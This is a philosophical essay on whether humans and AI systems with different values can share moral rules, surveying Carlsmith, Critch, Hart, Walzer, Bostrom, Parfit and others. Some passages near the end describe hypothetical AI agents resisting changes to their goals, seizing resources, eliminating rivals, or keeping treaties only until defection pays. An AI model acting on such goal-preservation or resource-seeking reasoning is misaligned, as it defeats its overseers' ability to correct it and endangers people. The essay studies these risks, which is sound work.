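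Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who love paperclips but are kind, obey the law, and fill only their own garages with boxes of paperclips. A liberal has no more reason to object to them than to stamp collectors. Carlsmith calls a wish to control what others do in their own space a "meddling preference". A utilitarian has such a preference if he wants a man who watches trashy television at home to take up Mozart instead. Liberal norms let people have different goals but require them to respect certain boundaries, deal with one another on mutually beneficial terms, and leave each other a good deal of freedom.

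However, agents need values to decide where the boundaries are. Carlsmith says that nobody may torture a child, even in their own living room with the blinds drawn. He is less sure whether a government may tax rich paperclip lovers to help the many poor people who prefer staples. He also admits that liberalism is not neutral and probably has to draw on specifically human values. If so, agents with different ends would have to agree on a fair amount about who owns what and who counts as a victim before they could share liberal rules.

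### Boundaries between distant agents

The mathematician Andrew Critch argues in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) that boundaries are missing from the basic assumptions of game theory and bargaining theory. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he gives examples such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch thinks that respect for boundaries may be a norm even between civilisations that can never contact each other.

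If such civilisations can each work out how the other would reason, each can act on the agreement they would have made. Critch thinks they could do this with written arguments. That would take less effort than simulating each other, as people often imagine they must, and would avoid an endless regress of simulations within simulations. He also thinks that a civilisation should look for norms almost everyone would find agreeable, rather than try to strike a deal with one particular partner, and that consent is a good candidate because beings need boundaries in order to exist at all. Aliens should obtain our consent before visiting Earth, just as a visitor should ask before entering a house.

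Critch's *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) applies Thomas Schelling's work on coordination to morality. If two people have to meet in Paris tomorrow and cannot communicate, both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to choose the obvious answer. Critch asks what beings from many successful civilisations would say if they had to call stealing "good" or "bad" and all tried to give the same answer. He expects them to say "bad", because any group that makes plans must be able to rely on its resources staying where it put them, and because it is hard even to describe a civilisation that runs on the principle that stealing is good. He argues similarly that they would call mutually beneficial trade good.

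Even if Critch is right, these beings might not leave our things alone, since he distinguishes recognising a norm from endorsing it, and both from following it. He recalls communities near where he grew up in which everyone would have known they were expected to call premarital sex "bad", although most people were having it. He also strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms.

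In the discussion of *Schelling goodness* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that a civilisation that robs only outsiders would find the question of whether stealing is good or bad badly posed, because it considers stealing from members bad and stealing from outsiders good. Critch replied that theft between groups is just theft at the next level up, since groups can belong to a larger system that gains from trade and suffers from conflict. This gives the robbers a good reason to reconsider if the larger system exists, but a weaker one if they have met only people who can't fight back.

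Another commenter imagined a civilisation of countless agents that all serve one central superintelligence, which conquered its planet. The agents take resources from each other without asking, because asking wastes time, and they may never consider whether stealing is wrong. Critch suggested that agents whose output others constantly seize are hardly separate agents. If so, the whole civilisation is a single agent with no experience of living among equals, and it might have no habit of asking before taking something from us.

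### Merging two goals into one

In a comment on *Acausal normalcy*, Wei Dai asked why civilisations would settle for norms at all. Each could work out its ultimate values and merge them with everyone else's into a single goal. In the example of the two regions, A and B could add up their values and agree to pursue whatever gives the highest total. One region each scores 20 and splitting both scores 12, so they would again choose one region each. (A theorem by John Harsanyi supports weighted sums of this kind under certain conditions.)

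If A and B really changed their goals in this way, they would have a common goal as well as common rules. A would work as hard for B's fishing as for its own sheep. They could dismiss their guards permanently, since neither would want to use a later advantage against the other. If each made the change because it expected to gain by its original values, neither would be imposing values on the other, as A would be if it had won a war and rewritten B.

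Critch answered that committing to a merger is risky, because one party may have exaggerated its preferences beforehand. Suppose A multiplies all its numbers by ten, so that it values the north at 100 and the south at 20. Giving each agent one region now scores 110, but giving A both regions scores 120, so the merged goal leaves B with nothing. Nash's product avoids this particular problem because it multiplies the agents' gains. If A inflates all its numbers, including what it expects from fighting, every product grows by the same factor and the ranking stays the same.

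But A could tell a cleverer lie. *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents*, a forum post, suggests that two agents who want to live together should start by telling each other their values, and a reply warns that either could misreport its values to get a better result. Suppose A pretends to want the coast as much as B does by claiming to value the north at 2 and the south at 10. Nash's rule would then give A the north and two fifths of the south, since each would appear to get 6. In fact A would get 10.8 and B would get 6, whereas both would have got 10 if A had been honest.

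So before merging, A and B would need some way to check each other's values. Critch concludes that boundaries are more basic than merged goals, because agents must first decide whether to merge, and how far. He cites the researcher Scott Garrabrant's observation that adding the agents' values is rather like having no boundary between them, while multiplying them is more like having one.

### Agents with little to offer

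Suppose A could conquer the south without losing anything. It would have 12, and no agreement could offer it more, so B would get nothing. Hobbes could ignore this possibility because he thought people were roughly equal in strength, since even the weakest can kill the strongest in his sleep or with the help of friends. A hen can't threaten people in this way, and Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Many readers will reject the theory for this reason, since a man who is cruel to an infant nobody will avenge has not broken any bargain.

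Gauthier does protect the weak to some extent, by requiring bargainers to observe what he calls the Lockean proviso. According to *Right Constraints?* (Lehning, 1990), the proviso forbids worsening anyone's situation "except where this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own position". A worsens B's situation by leaving B worse off than if A had been absent. If B is starving on the beach, A may not take B's last fish, but A may sail past with a full hold of fish, because B would have starved anyway.

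A strong agent may have no reason to accept even this much. Gauthier argues that people do not willingly keep agreements that build on earlier coercion. He gives the example of masters who free their slaves on the understanding that they will go on serving. Both sides expect to gain, since the masters no longer have to enforce obedience and the slaves are no longer whipped. Once free, though, the former slaves see no reason to serve. The argument matters to masters who want willing servants, but a master who finds it easy enough to use force can keep doing so.

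People who have something to offer may also get a poor deal. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* asks whether the social inequalities that Gauthier's bargain would fix in place are acceptable. If a rich man and a poor man each concede the same fraction of what they could have claimed, the rich man may still get most of the gains.

The strong often care about the weak, as when parents bargain on behalf of their children or a farmer is fond of his hens. The weaker party is then protected by the stronger party's values rather than by the terms of the agreement.

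### Truce and principle

Suppose that A and B have lived with their boundary for years, and then A invents a weapon. A fight would now leave A with 9 and B with 1. Nash's rule now gives A the north and a fifth of the south, because their gains over fighting, 1.4 and 7, have a product of 9.8, while the old boundary gives only 1 × 9 = 9. The boundary moves because A would do better in a fight, although neither of them values anything differently and A hardly wants the extra land.

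B may well accept this, since 8 is much better than 1. Hobbes thought that outside civil society even a promise to pay a robber a ransom is binding. In such cases nobody has imposed a value on B, who still cares only about fishing and has excellent reasons to accept the terms. But A is responsible for those reasons, and it would be misleading to call the result an agreement between equals.

John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), calls an arrangement like this a modus vivendi. Each side keeps to the terms because, given the present balance of power, it does best by keeping to them. His example is Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler ought to uphold the true religion, and they tolerated each other only because neither could win. If either had become strong enough, it would have stopped. Rawls contrasts this truce with principles that people hold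 for moral reasons, each drawing on his own religion or philosophy, and would therefore keep even if their own side came to dominate. (He calls agreement on such principles an overlapping consensus.)

Carlsmith finds a similar contrast in Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. In Yudkowsky's picture, only hard power and ethics make agents respect a boundary, though Carlsmith leaves open whether that picture is right. Liberal norms are useful in practice mostly because they let agents of comparable power avoid fighting. Carlsmith thinks humans and AI systems may go through a period in which their power is comparable enough for this to matter, but agreements that rest on these practical benefits alone would be in danger once the period ended. He has also argued in a talk that value systems that seek growth and power for their own sake may outcompete better ones. If so, an agent that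 keeps its principles even when they put it at a disadvantage could gradually lose the power to defend them.

Rawls thought that people who at first accept toleration only as a truce may come to value it as they see what it does for them. Most people's religious and philosophical views are loose enough to leave room for this, so they can value toleration without giving up those views. Carlsmith suggests that people now value cooperation and respect for boundaries for their own sake partly because conditions earlier in human history favoured those who practised them. Similarly, a boy who waits his turn because the others would shout at him usually grows into a man who would feel ashamed to push in.

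Such people come to value the rule, or perhaps keeping their word. A could become deeply attached to respecting the boundary and still have no interest in fish. So habit can give agents a common value, though probably a narrow one.

Habit also doesn't lead every agent to value the rules it follows. Critch notes that evolution and discussion can turn means into ends, but also ends into means. Humans pick up values from what they repeatedly do. An AI system with fixed goals, which kept recalculating whether peace served them, might keep a treaty for a thousand years without coming to value it. Its neighbours might not be able to tell until peace no longer served its goals.

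## The thin morality found inside different full moralities

The ancient Egyptians and the ancient Chinese both banned murder without negotiating the ban with each other. Perhaps agents whose values formed separately don't have to bargain over every common rule, because some of the rules are already in their moral codes. If so, we can look for a common system by comparing those codes and finding the rules they share.

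### Marching in Prague

*Thick and Thin* (Walzer, 1994) starts from a television clip of people marching through Prague in late 1989, some carrying signs with only the word "Truth" or "Justice" on them. Walzer knew little about Czech culture and had never lived under communism, but he understood the signs immediately and felt he could have carried one. By "truth" the marchers meant that their leaders should stop lying to them, not a philosophical theory of truth. By "justice" they meant an end to arbitrary arrests, the same law for everyone and no more privileges for party officials.

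The marchers would have said that everyone in the world should support them. But when they later had to design a health care system, they would have looked for one that suited their own history, without expecting other countries to copy it. Walzer calls the first kind of moral argument thin and the second thick. People insist passionately on thin demands, whereas thick morality involves a good deal of compromise and qualification.

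Walzer thinks morality is thick from the beginning, and here he rejects his earlier picture of thin morality as a core that different cultures elaborate differently. A child in Prague learns to share her toys, to greet her grandmother's friends politely and not to tell tales, all at about the same time. She doesn't first learn justice in general and then the Czech version of it. People separate out the thin part only on special occasions, such as a revolution, when strangers recognise what the protesters are protesting against. Roberts calls this a "thin reiterative universalism", in which similar demands recur in different places although no single law covers everyone.

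### No moral Esperanto

Walzer thinks we could list these demands. The list would probably consist of prohibitions, such as rules against murder, deceit, torture, oppression and tyranny. But he denies that anyone could write it in a neutral moral language. Americans and Europeans of his time would write about rights, because that is how they talk about morality at home. He compares this to Esperanto, which is supposed to be everyone's second language but is much closer to European languages than to any others. (Oddly, Virvidakis, in *Moral Minimalism in the Political Realm*, credits Walzer with offering a kind of "moral Esperanto", though he also notes that Walzer refuses to build a universal ethics on it.)

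This does not seem a serious obstacle to common values. Walzer himself assumes that people can translate talk of rights into other moral vocabularies. Cohen's Confucian objects to arbitrary arrest because of duty and an American may object because of rights, but both support a ban on it, even if neither can state the ban in neutral words.

Walzer's other reason for denying that thin morality can stand alone is more convincing. Thin morality consists only of the features that full moralities share, and anyone proposing an alternative to tyranny needs more than that. The Czechs could condemn the secret police by appealing only to the ban on tyranny, but they needed a fuller morality to decide who should own the factories. Walzer would have recommended social democracy to them, knowing that only some people in Prague would agree.

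The philosopher Jürgen Habermas looks for the common part in procedures instead. He thinks people who disagree about justice can still accept the same rules for arguing about it, and that their moral codes are the unfinished results of such arguments. Walzer objects that these rules are already thick, because they require speakers to be free and equal and, as Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* explains, to claim rights of free speech and treat one another with tolerance and respect. These are largely the values of liberals and social democrats. Village elders, for example, can argue sincerely about justice without believing that their grandchildren have an equal right to speak.

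The elders do give each other reasons, and so treat each other as people who can judge reasons, as a defender of Habermas could point out. But this gives the grandchildren no standing, because the elders are not trying to persuade them of anything.

### Hart's minimum

Walzer finds thin morality by noticing what people recognise. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart tried to explain why certain rules would turn up everywhere. Much of the relevant chapter is reprinted in michaelgheller's *Laws and Morals, by H.L.A. Hart*. Traditional theories of natural law hold that reason can discover principles that human laws must follow to be valid. Hart did not accept this, but he thought the theories contained some good sense, which he called the minimum content of natural law.

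His argument assumes that people generally want to go on living. He then adds five obvious facts about them:

1. People can injure and kill one another, so they need rules against violence.
2. They are roughly equal. Nobody is strong enough to dominate the others for long without help, so everyone has a reason to accept limits in return for the others' doing so.
3. Their altruism is limited. Angels would not need rules against harming each other, and devils who did not care what happened to themselves would not keep them.
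4. Food, clothing and shelter are scarce, so people need some form of property, if only to protect a crop until they can eat it. They also have to divide up the work, so they need ways to trade and to bind themselves by promises.
5. Their foresight and willpower are limited. Some people will break the rules even though everyone gains from them, so there must be sanctions to protect those who would keep them willingly.

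Hart stresses that these facts give people reasons for having the rules. Suppose psychologists found that people follow rules only if their parents fed them in a certain way as infants. This might explain why a society has rules, but it would not be anybody's reason for wanting them. Because Hart's facts do give reasons, agents who had never met could each work through his five steps and arrive at the same rules without anyone imposing them.

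Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, wrote that beyond survival, people's purposes in living together are "too conflicting and varying" to support many more necessary rules. For example, Aristotle counted cultivating the intellect among the proper ends of human life, and Aquinas counted knowing God, but many people reject both.

Hart's minimum also doesn't require the law to protect everyone, a requirement most readers would want to include. A legal system can meet it while protecting only slave owners from violence and theft. Hart knew this and thought that the slaves would have no reason to obey except fear, and "every moral reason to revolt".

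### Three longer lists

The philosopher P. F. Strawson's *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* (1961) begins with the great variety of ideals that people find attractive, such as honour, contemplation, luxury and service to others. Even one person may be drawn to several that he could not combine in one life. But people can pursue hardly any ideal outside a society, and a society can't exist unless its members regularly do what others expect of them. On what Strawson calls the minimal interpretation, morality is just the observance of whatever rules make a society possible, "a kind of public convenience".

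Strawson finds this idea useful but inadequate. A slave benefits from there being some rules or other, but he may gain nothing from the rules he lives under. For his duties to count as moral, the system must also make demands on other people, including his master, in his interest. Most people must also accept some claims on them even when doing so isn't in their interest. A clever hypocrite can exploit such a system only because most people do accept these claims.

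Strawson concludes that almost any moral system will include some obligation to help others, some obligation not to injure them, some degree of honesty, and justice in the abstract sense that nobody may insist on his own claims while refusing to acknowledge anyone else's. He deliberately keeps these items vague, since there is no reason to expect more detailed duties to recur in every society. Spartans, for example, may owe certain things only to other Spartans, and a king may owe his subjects things that nobody else owes them.

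Ethics Sage's *The Search for a Common Set of Moral Values* summarises a similar list from Sissela Bok's book *Common Values*. The list covers duties of care and reciprocity; limits on violence, deceit and betrayal; and procedures and standards for settling conflicts justly. According to Menrva Books' description of the book, Bok chose values that even the earliest human communities had to work out in order to survive and thrive. She wants the list to be short enough to leave room for cultural diversity and to give people from different traditions a place to start talking.

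Bok describes her values as the "bare bones" of grander ones such as love, truth and integrity. Rushworth Kidder interviewed 24 thinkers from around the world and produced a global code that includes love, freedom, unity and tolerance. Bok's choice seems wise, because it is much easier to find out whether a society punishes betrayal than whether it believes in love.

John Rawls, whose idea of an overlapping consensus came up in connection with religious toleration, does not build his principles by comparing existing codes. In *Political Liberalism* he starts from ideas familiar in democratic societies, such as that citizens are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation. He works out principles of justice from these ideas and, like Cohen with human rights, leaves people to find their own reasons for accepting them. For example, a Christian may support freedom of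 religion because she thinks forced faith is worthless, a Kantian because he values autonomy, and a utilitarian because free people tend to be happier.

Rawls does not ask people to agree on more than this. He thinks even reasonable people will keep disagreeing about religion and the meaning of life as long as they are free, so a state would have to use force to unite them behind one complete doctrine.

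| Author | What is on the list | Reason for including it | Reason for stopping there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walzer | Rules against murder, deceit, torture, oppression and tyranny | Full moralities repeat them | The rest belongs to each culture |
| Hart | Limits on violence, property, promises, sanctions | People could not survive together without them | Beyond survival, people's purposes conflict |
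| Strawson | Reciprocal justice, mutual aid, non-injury, honesty | Few would accept a system that ignored these interests | Detailed duties depend on the society and on one's place in it |
| Bok | Care and reciprocity, limits on violence, deceit and betrayal, just procedures | Even the earliest communities needed them | To leave room for diversity |
| Rawls | Basic rights, liberties and opportunities, with the means to use them | Citizens can support them for different reasons | Free people will not agree on a complete doctrine |

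All five lists limit violence (Rawls's does so by counting the integrity of the person among the basic liberties), but they agree on little else. Hart requires people to keep promises but has no general rule against lying. Strawson and Bok expect people to help each other, while most of Hart's rules are only prohibitions. Walzer's ban on tyranny would exclude some legal systems that meet Hart's minimum. Rawls's list is probably the most demanding, and he drew it up only for citizens of democracies.

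### Agents to whom Hart's facts do not apply

Hart derives his rules from facts about human beings, so we can change the facts and see which rules are left. In 1958 he imagined people with impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, who could extract food from the air. He thought they would not need rules against violence and theft in the way we do.

This example changes two facts at once. If the crabs had perfect shells but still needed to grow cabbages, they could starve one another by stealing the cabbages, so they would need property but no ban on violence. If they lived on air but had soft bodies, they would need a ban on violence but could probably do without property in food. If nothing threatened their survival, Hart's argument would give them no rules, because it starts from the wish to survive. But they might still want other things. Two crabs who wanted to build a tower that neither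 could build alone would have reason to make and keep promises. If one broke its promise, the other could not physically hurt it but could refuse to build with it again.

Next, suppose one agent is far stronger than the rest. Hart thought the weak would have to submit on the best terms they could get and live under the strong agent's "protection". The weak would still need all of Hart's rules among themselves. But the strong agent, like A when it could conquer the south without losing anything, would have no reason to accept limits unless it needed the weak agents' work. Several such strong agents might fight now and then, and agree on rules for matters not worth a war.

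Strength depends partly on who can work together. The chapter *Justice*, from the Gifford Lectures, notes that rough equals can join forces to resist a tyrant, but also to subjugate other people who are by nature their equals. If a giant can defeat any fifty villagers but no more, sixty villagers who trust each other can hold it off. Their promises to one another may then protect them better than any rule they could get the giant to accept. But the sixty could use the same trust to rob the ten villagers they left out.

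Copying affects more of the rules. Hart observed that our moral and legal life depends on our ability to recognise one another as the same individuals over long periods. Suppose Cleo can make perfect copies of herself, including her memories, and someone destroys her on Thursday, leaving a copy she made on Monday. If she wants only somebody with her memories and plans to carry on, she has lost three days, and the ban on killing her is little more than a rule against damaging property. But if she wants this particular Cleo to live, the copy doesn't give her what she wants, and she needs the ban as much as we do.

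Promises become more complicated when agents can copy themselves. Suppose Cleo promises Ben ten days' work and then makes two copies of herself. All three remember making the promise. Ben could be owed ten days from the original, ten days in total from the three of them, or ten days from each. Any of these rules might work, but Cleo and Ben have to choose one. Sanctions would also have to change. Otherwise Cleo could make a copy, have it rob Ben and give her the money, and then delete it, leaving no culprit to punish. Ben would want a rule that made Cleo answer for what her copies did.

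Property would matter even more than it does now, because every copy needs space and something to run on. But dividing things equally among everyone would no longer make sense, since Cleo could triple her share by making two copies of herself. If copying were easy enough, there might soon be a thousand Cleos, and Ben would be like a villager facing the giant.

The Cleos' values would determine whether they needed rules for dealing with one another. If each cared only that suffering end, they would be much like Hart's angels, and might need only a way to coordinate. If each wanted "that I survive", a thousand Cleos sharing one power supply would be as dangerous to each other as Ann and Ben were with their single dose.

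The ban on violence, which looks like the most basic of Hart's rules, loses much of its point when agents can't be injured or don't mind losing a copy of themselves. Promises are useful more widely, to any agents that can gain from one another's future actions and keep track of who promised what. Property rules are also useful wherever things are scarce. None of these rules reliably protects the weak from an agent that needs nothing from them.

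### Agreeing on a word

The main criticism of thin morality is that people may agree on a word without agreeing on anything else. Communists, libertarians and the Taliban, for example, all believe in justice. Ethics Sage leaves civility off its list of common values because it means different things in different societies. It also describes the case of Michael Fay, an American whom Singapore caned in 1994 for vandalism. Many Americans thought the punishment was far too harsh, while Singaporeans thought strict punishments were necessary to protect people and property. Both sides presumably believed in fairness, so by the same reasoning fairness should not be on the list either.

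Walzer accepts much of this. Modern readers readily agree with the command "Justice, justice, shalt thou pursue" in Deuteronomy because they fill in their own idea of justice. If a historian explained in detail what the author meant, many would stop agreeing but would still recognise it as an account of justice.

His reply is that people agree about certain wrongs, not just about words. The prophet Isaiah condemned "grinding the face of the poor", and we know this is unjust even if we have no idea what he thought the poor should get instead. The marchers in Prague also objected to specific wrongs, such as arbitrary arrests. Two people can both object to imprisonment without trial while disagreeing about almost everything a fair trial would involve.

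This answer is good, but it works best when everyone agrees on who can be wronged. Law & Liberty objects that many cultures have permitted slavery, caste and vile treatment of defeated enemies. In the afterword to the new edition of his book, Walzer points to the rules of war as the best example of thin morality. He thinks every religion and high civilisation has understood that soldiers should spare non-combatants, even though armies often kill them. That may be right, but this shared rule doesn't help people whom a society mistreats in peacetime without thinking it wrong.

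Walzer says that a morality whose followers could not respond to other people's pain and oppression would be deficient, but he may not be entitled to this claim. If thin morality is just what full moralities repeat, then a code that ignores the suffering of slaves is evidence that the rule against doing so is less widely shared than he thought, rather than a violation of a shared rule. To call the code deficient, he needs a standard that does not depend on how many codes include it.

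Walzer can say that he is judging by his own thick morality, because nobody can judge from anywhere else. The political philosopher Brian Barry complained that justice then becomes whatever a society's conventions make it. Gregory, in *The Moral Ontology of Walzerian Social Criticism*, replies that Barry has the same problem, since every moral theory must either take some principle for granted or rely on convention. Even if Gregory is right, he has shown only that Walzer is no worse off than his critics, and a slave owner could still say that he too is judging by his own morality.

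It is also not entirely clear what the spectators and the marchers had in common. Almost everyone hates being at the mercy of a tyrant, but the value "that nobody tyrannise over us" has the same form as "that I survive". People can hold the first passionately and still tyrannise over others. For example, the Roman senators who killed Julius Caesar in the name of liberty owned many slaves.

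## The case that independent agents need share no values

Hart and the others drew up their lists with human beings in mind, and even so the lists have little in common. A sceptic might say that independent agents need share no values at all. This could mean that nothing guarantees a common value, because two agents can both be clever and reasonable and still care about completely different things. It could also mean that agents can live together well without a common value. People often hold one of these views without the other. Someone who fears that humans and AI systems will have no values in common, and expects a war as a result, thinks agents need shared values to live together. A missionary may be sure that everyone will eventually see the truth, but find that he can trade with unbelievers in the meantime.

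### Intelligence and goals

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines final goals as those an agent pursues for their own sake, and intelligence as roughly its skill at predicting, planning and finding means to its ends. If the thesis is true, an extremely intelligent agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. This is easier to accept given how narrowly he defines intelligence, since the same skills can serve very different goals.

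One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is really worth wanting, and would then want it. David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and if he was right the objection fails. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, an agent might have some other desire strong enough to override them. It might also be brilliant at planning and never acquire the moral beliefs, because it lacks some other ability that they require. Or its makers might have built it so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. (Davidson would not count that last agent as having values at all.)

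The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't make it easy to give a mind whatever goal we like. To guess what goals real minds will have, he looks at where they come from. An intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so it could plausibly care about food, injury and its young. A digital copy of a human brain might inherit that person's motives. An AI system need not care about any of these things, and Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build one that counts sand than one with human-like values. If he is right, goals unlike ours are likely as well as possible, but that is a further claim about engineering, which the orthogonality thesis does not support. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, worries that people bias the argument by constantly imagining AI systems obsessed with paperclips. He suggests also imagining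 a system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of what those words mean.

### Arguments that some mind would reject

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that no argument could persuade every possible mind, so even a good argument might not talk the sand-counter out of its goal. A mind is a physical system, so when it accepts an argument, something physical happens in it, such as a transistor's output going to +3 volts. Someone could build an almost identical mind with a tiny grey man hidden under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. The second mind would consider the same argument and not accept it. Yudkowsky concludes that compulsion is "a property of minds that process arguments", not of the arguments themselves.

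He also points out that if we count only the minds that a trillion bits can describe, a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth chances to be false. This argument proves less than the grey man example, because some claims are true of all those minds however many there are, such as the claim that they obey the laws of physics.

The argument applies to plain facts as well as values. Suppose one mind draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel and, by a standard rule, puts the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7. Another mind that saw the same draws but started with different assumptions about the barrel could put the chance at 2/7 without breaking any law of probability. Yudkowsky does not infer that the contents of the barrel are a matter of opinion. By the same reasoning, a moral realist can accept that some possible mind would never agree that torture is wrong, and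 still hold that the mind is mistaken.

However, survival constrains beliefs about facts more than it constrains values. A mind that draws the wrong conclusion from "the ice is thin" will probably not last long, so the minds we meet will tend to agree about thin ice. The sand-counter would cross the lake as safely as anyone. Its goal doesn't make it worse at dealing with the world, so selection won't eliminate it unless the goal leads it to neglect its own survival.

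Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might persuade every human with an intact brain. If so, humans could come to share a value through argument, even though the same arguments would not persuade the sand-counter.

### Strange values without any mistake

Bostrom leaves open whether an agent with bizarre goals would be irrational. Sharon Street argues in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that it need not be. The title refers to Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day, but when Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone else. Parfit thought this pattern of concern was plainly irrational.

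On one interpretation, the man's preferences change at midnight, and he then bitterly regrets having booked Tuesday's operation without an anaesthetic. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are then in effect working against each other, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post about her paper, agrees that such changes of preference complicate the case. It is hard to call him coherent if he spends Monday acting against the preferences he will have on Tuesday.

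Other eccentrics avoid this problem. One devotes his life to counting blades of grass, and another, an imaginary version of the emperor Caligula, wants above all to torture people for fun. By stipulation, each knows all the facts, reasons flawlessly and has no conflicting values. On Street's view, an agent's reasons depend on what that agent values, so the grass-counter really has reason to count grass and Caligula really has reason to torture. The rest of us still have excellent reasons to stop Caligula, but they come from our values rather than his.

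Street's examples are a problem for the hope of common values even if her theory is false, as many people believe because of Caligula. If Parfit is right, Caligula has a decisive reason not to torture anyone, but he shares only that reason with his victims and not a value, like the agent that understood Ben's pain and did nothing. To avoid this result, a critic would have to show that Caligula's values contain a hidden contradiction. Korsgaard tried to do this by arguing that anyone who values anything must value humanity, but few philosophers think she succeeded.

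Street's examples, like the orthogonality thesis, are about what is possible. A real emperor who enjoyed torture would almost certainly also want friends, fear death, and resent being laughed at, and someone could appeal to those values.

### Parfit's reply

Parfit thought that some things matter whatever we want. He thought everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, and that this is as evident as 1 + 1 = 2. But he was troubled that thoughtful people disagree about ethics, because if others were as well placed as he was to see the truth and still disagreed, he might be wrong. He therefore claimed that nearly all of us would have similar moral beliefs if we all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences.

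Parfit's main evidence came from moral philosophy. According to the London Review of Books' *On What Matters*, he thought that Immanuel Kant and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick were "climbing the same mountain" by different routes. Suppose a surgeon could secretly kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. A utilitarian who judges rules by their results can forbid this because people would stay away from hospitals if surgeons could do it. A follower of Kant asks whether everyone could rationally will a principle that allowed it, and a contractualist asks whether anyone could reasonably reject that principle. Parfit argued that the best versions of all three theories support the same principles. The theories still give different reasons why the surgeon must not kill, but that need not matter, as Maritain saw with human rights.

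This convergence is impressive, but the three theories developed in one intellectual tradition, among philosophers who read one another's books. Their agreement is some evidence of what well-read humans would come to think, but very little evidence of what the sand-counter would think. Parfit also thought that non-religious ethics was a very young subject, so today's disagreements may not last. That is possible, but chemists had experiments to settle their early disputes, which moral philosophers lack. And if we assume that anyone who still disagrees must be under a distorting influence, no disagreement could count as evidence against convergence.

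Parfit's claim is also about beliefs, and he accepted that a moral belief need not motivate the person who has it. Even if everyone came to believe that suffering is bad, some of them might do nothing about it. Other agents might refuse to discuss ethics at all. Bostrom points out that an agent can usually expect its present goals to be better achieved if it keeps them, which gives it a reason to stop anyone from changing them. If the sand-counter expected a course in ethics to end its desire to count sand, it would have a good reason not to take the course.

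Realists have a better answer to the argument that convergence is unlikely simply because so many value systems are possible. Street compares our chance of having found an independent moral truth to the chance of winning a lottery. We know that every lottery ticket has the same chance because we know how the draw works, but nobody has shown that every value system is equally likely to be true. Nor is every system equally likely to turn up in a real agent, just as houses with a front door on the roof are rare even though there are countless ways to build one.

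Carlsmith takes a middle position. His best guess is that two agents whose values differ slightly can end up with the same values after reflecting as well as they can. He expects that small variations on a single person would often do so. He also wouldn't be surprised to find that he thought the futures various other people would choose on reflection were pretty great. He separately discusses value fragility, the question of how much a small remaining difference would matter. These are guesses, and he admits that the idea of values "on reflection" is ambiguous, but they give some hope that people who are already fairly alike could come to share values.

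### Wanting the same things for different ends

Agents with very different final goals may still want many of the same means, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. The sand-counter cannot count if somebody destroys it, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value its life for its own sake. More intelligence, better technology and more resources would also help it count, and they would help the machine that calculates pi too. Even an agent that wanted just 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to check again and again that it had made 32.

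This list is not a common value system. The sand-counter's goal is "that I have the electricity", which, like "that I survive", refers to the agent that holds it. Suppose a power station supplies 10 units of electricity, and two computers both want as many digits of pi as possible to be calculated, no matter which of them does it. One calculates 3 million digits per unit and the other only 1 million. If they split the power equally, they will produce 20 million digits. If the slower one gives up its share and switches itself off, the faster one will produce 30 million, so the slower one should do that. It wanted to survive only as a means to the goal they share, and it gives up that wish as soon as survival stops serving the goal.

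If the sand-counter replaces the slower computer, it wants the same 10 units but has no interest in pi, so each machine loses whatever the other gets. They might bargain over the electricity, as A and B did over land. But each would do better if the other disappeared, and a strong enough machine might eliminate its rival. Bostrom warns that people could be in the same position, since to such an agent we are both possible threats and physical resources. If the sand-counter ran on sunlight and the other machine on coal, they could probably leave each other alone.

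Agents that use the same means to their ends don't always come into conflict. Two agents can both use the same map, for example, because one can copy it without taking it from the other.

### Living together without agreement

The sceptic's other claim is that agents don't need common values to live together. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, argue this about human societies and the AI systems within them. They object to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom would end up agreeing on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They think a theory of AI safety can likewise do without rational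 convergence.

Another argument against expecting people to agree in Parfit's ideal conditions is that some disagreements persist however much people learn and however long they talk. For example, some people think fairness means equal shares, while others want to divide things by need, effort or rank. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since nobody has observed people in those ideal conditions. But it is a good reason not to wait for agreement before deciding how to live together.

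According to Leibo and colleagues, conventions, norms and institutions hold a society together, like the stitches in a patchwork quilt. These can work even if many people dislike them. Someone who loses a lawsuit may accept the ruling because she thinks the court is legitimate. Others may obey a rule because the state forces them to, because they profit from it, or out of habit. Members of opposing parties can pass laws together while disagreeing about almost everything, as long as they follow the rules of the legislature.

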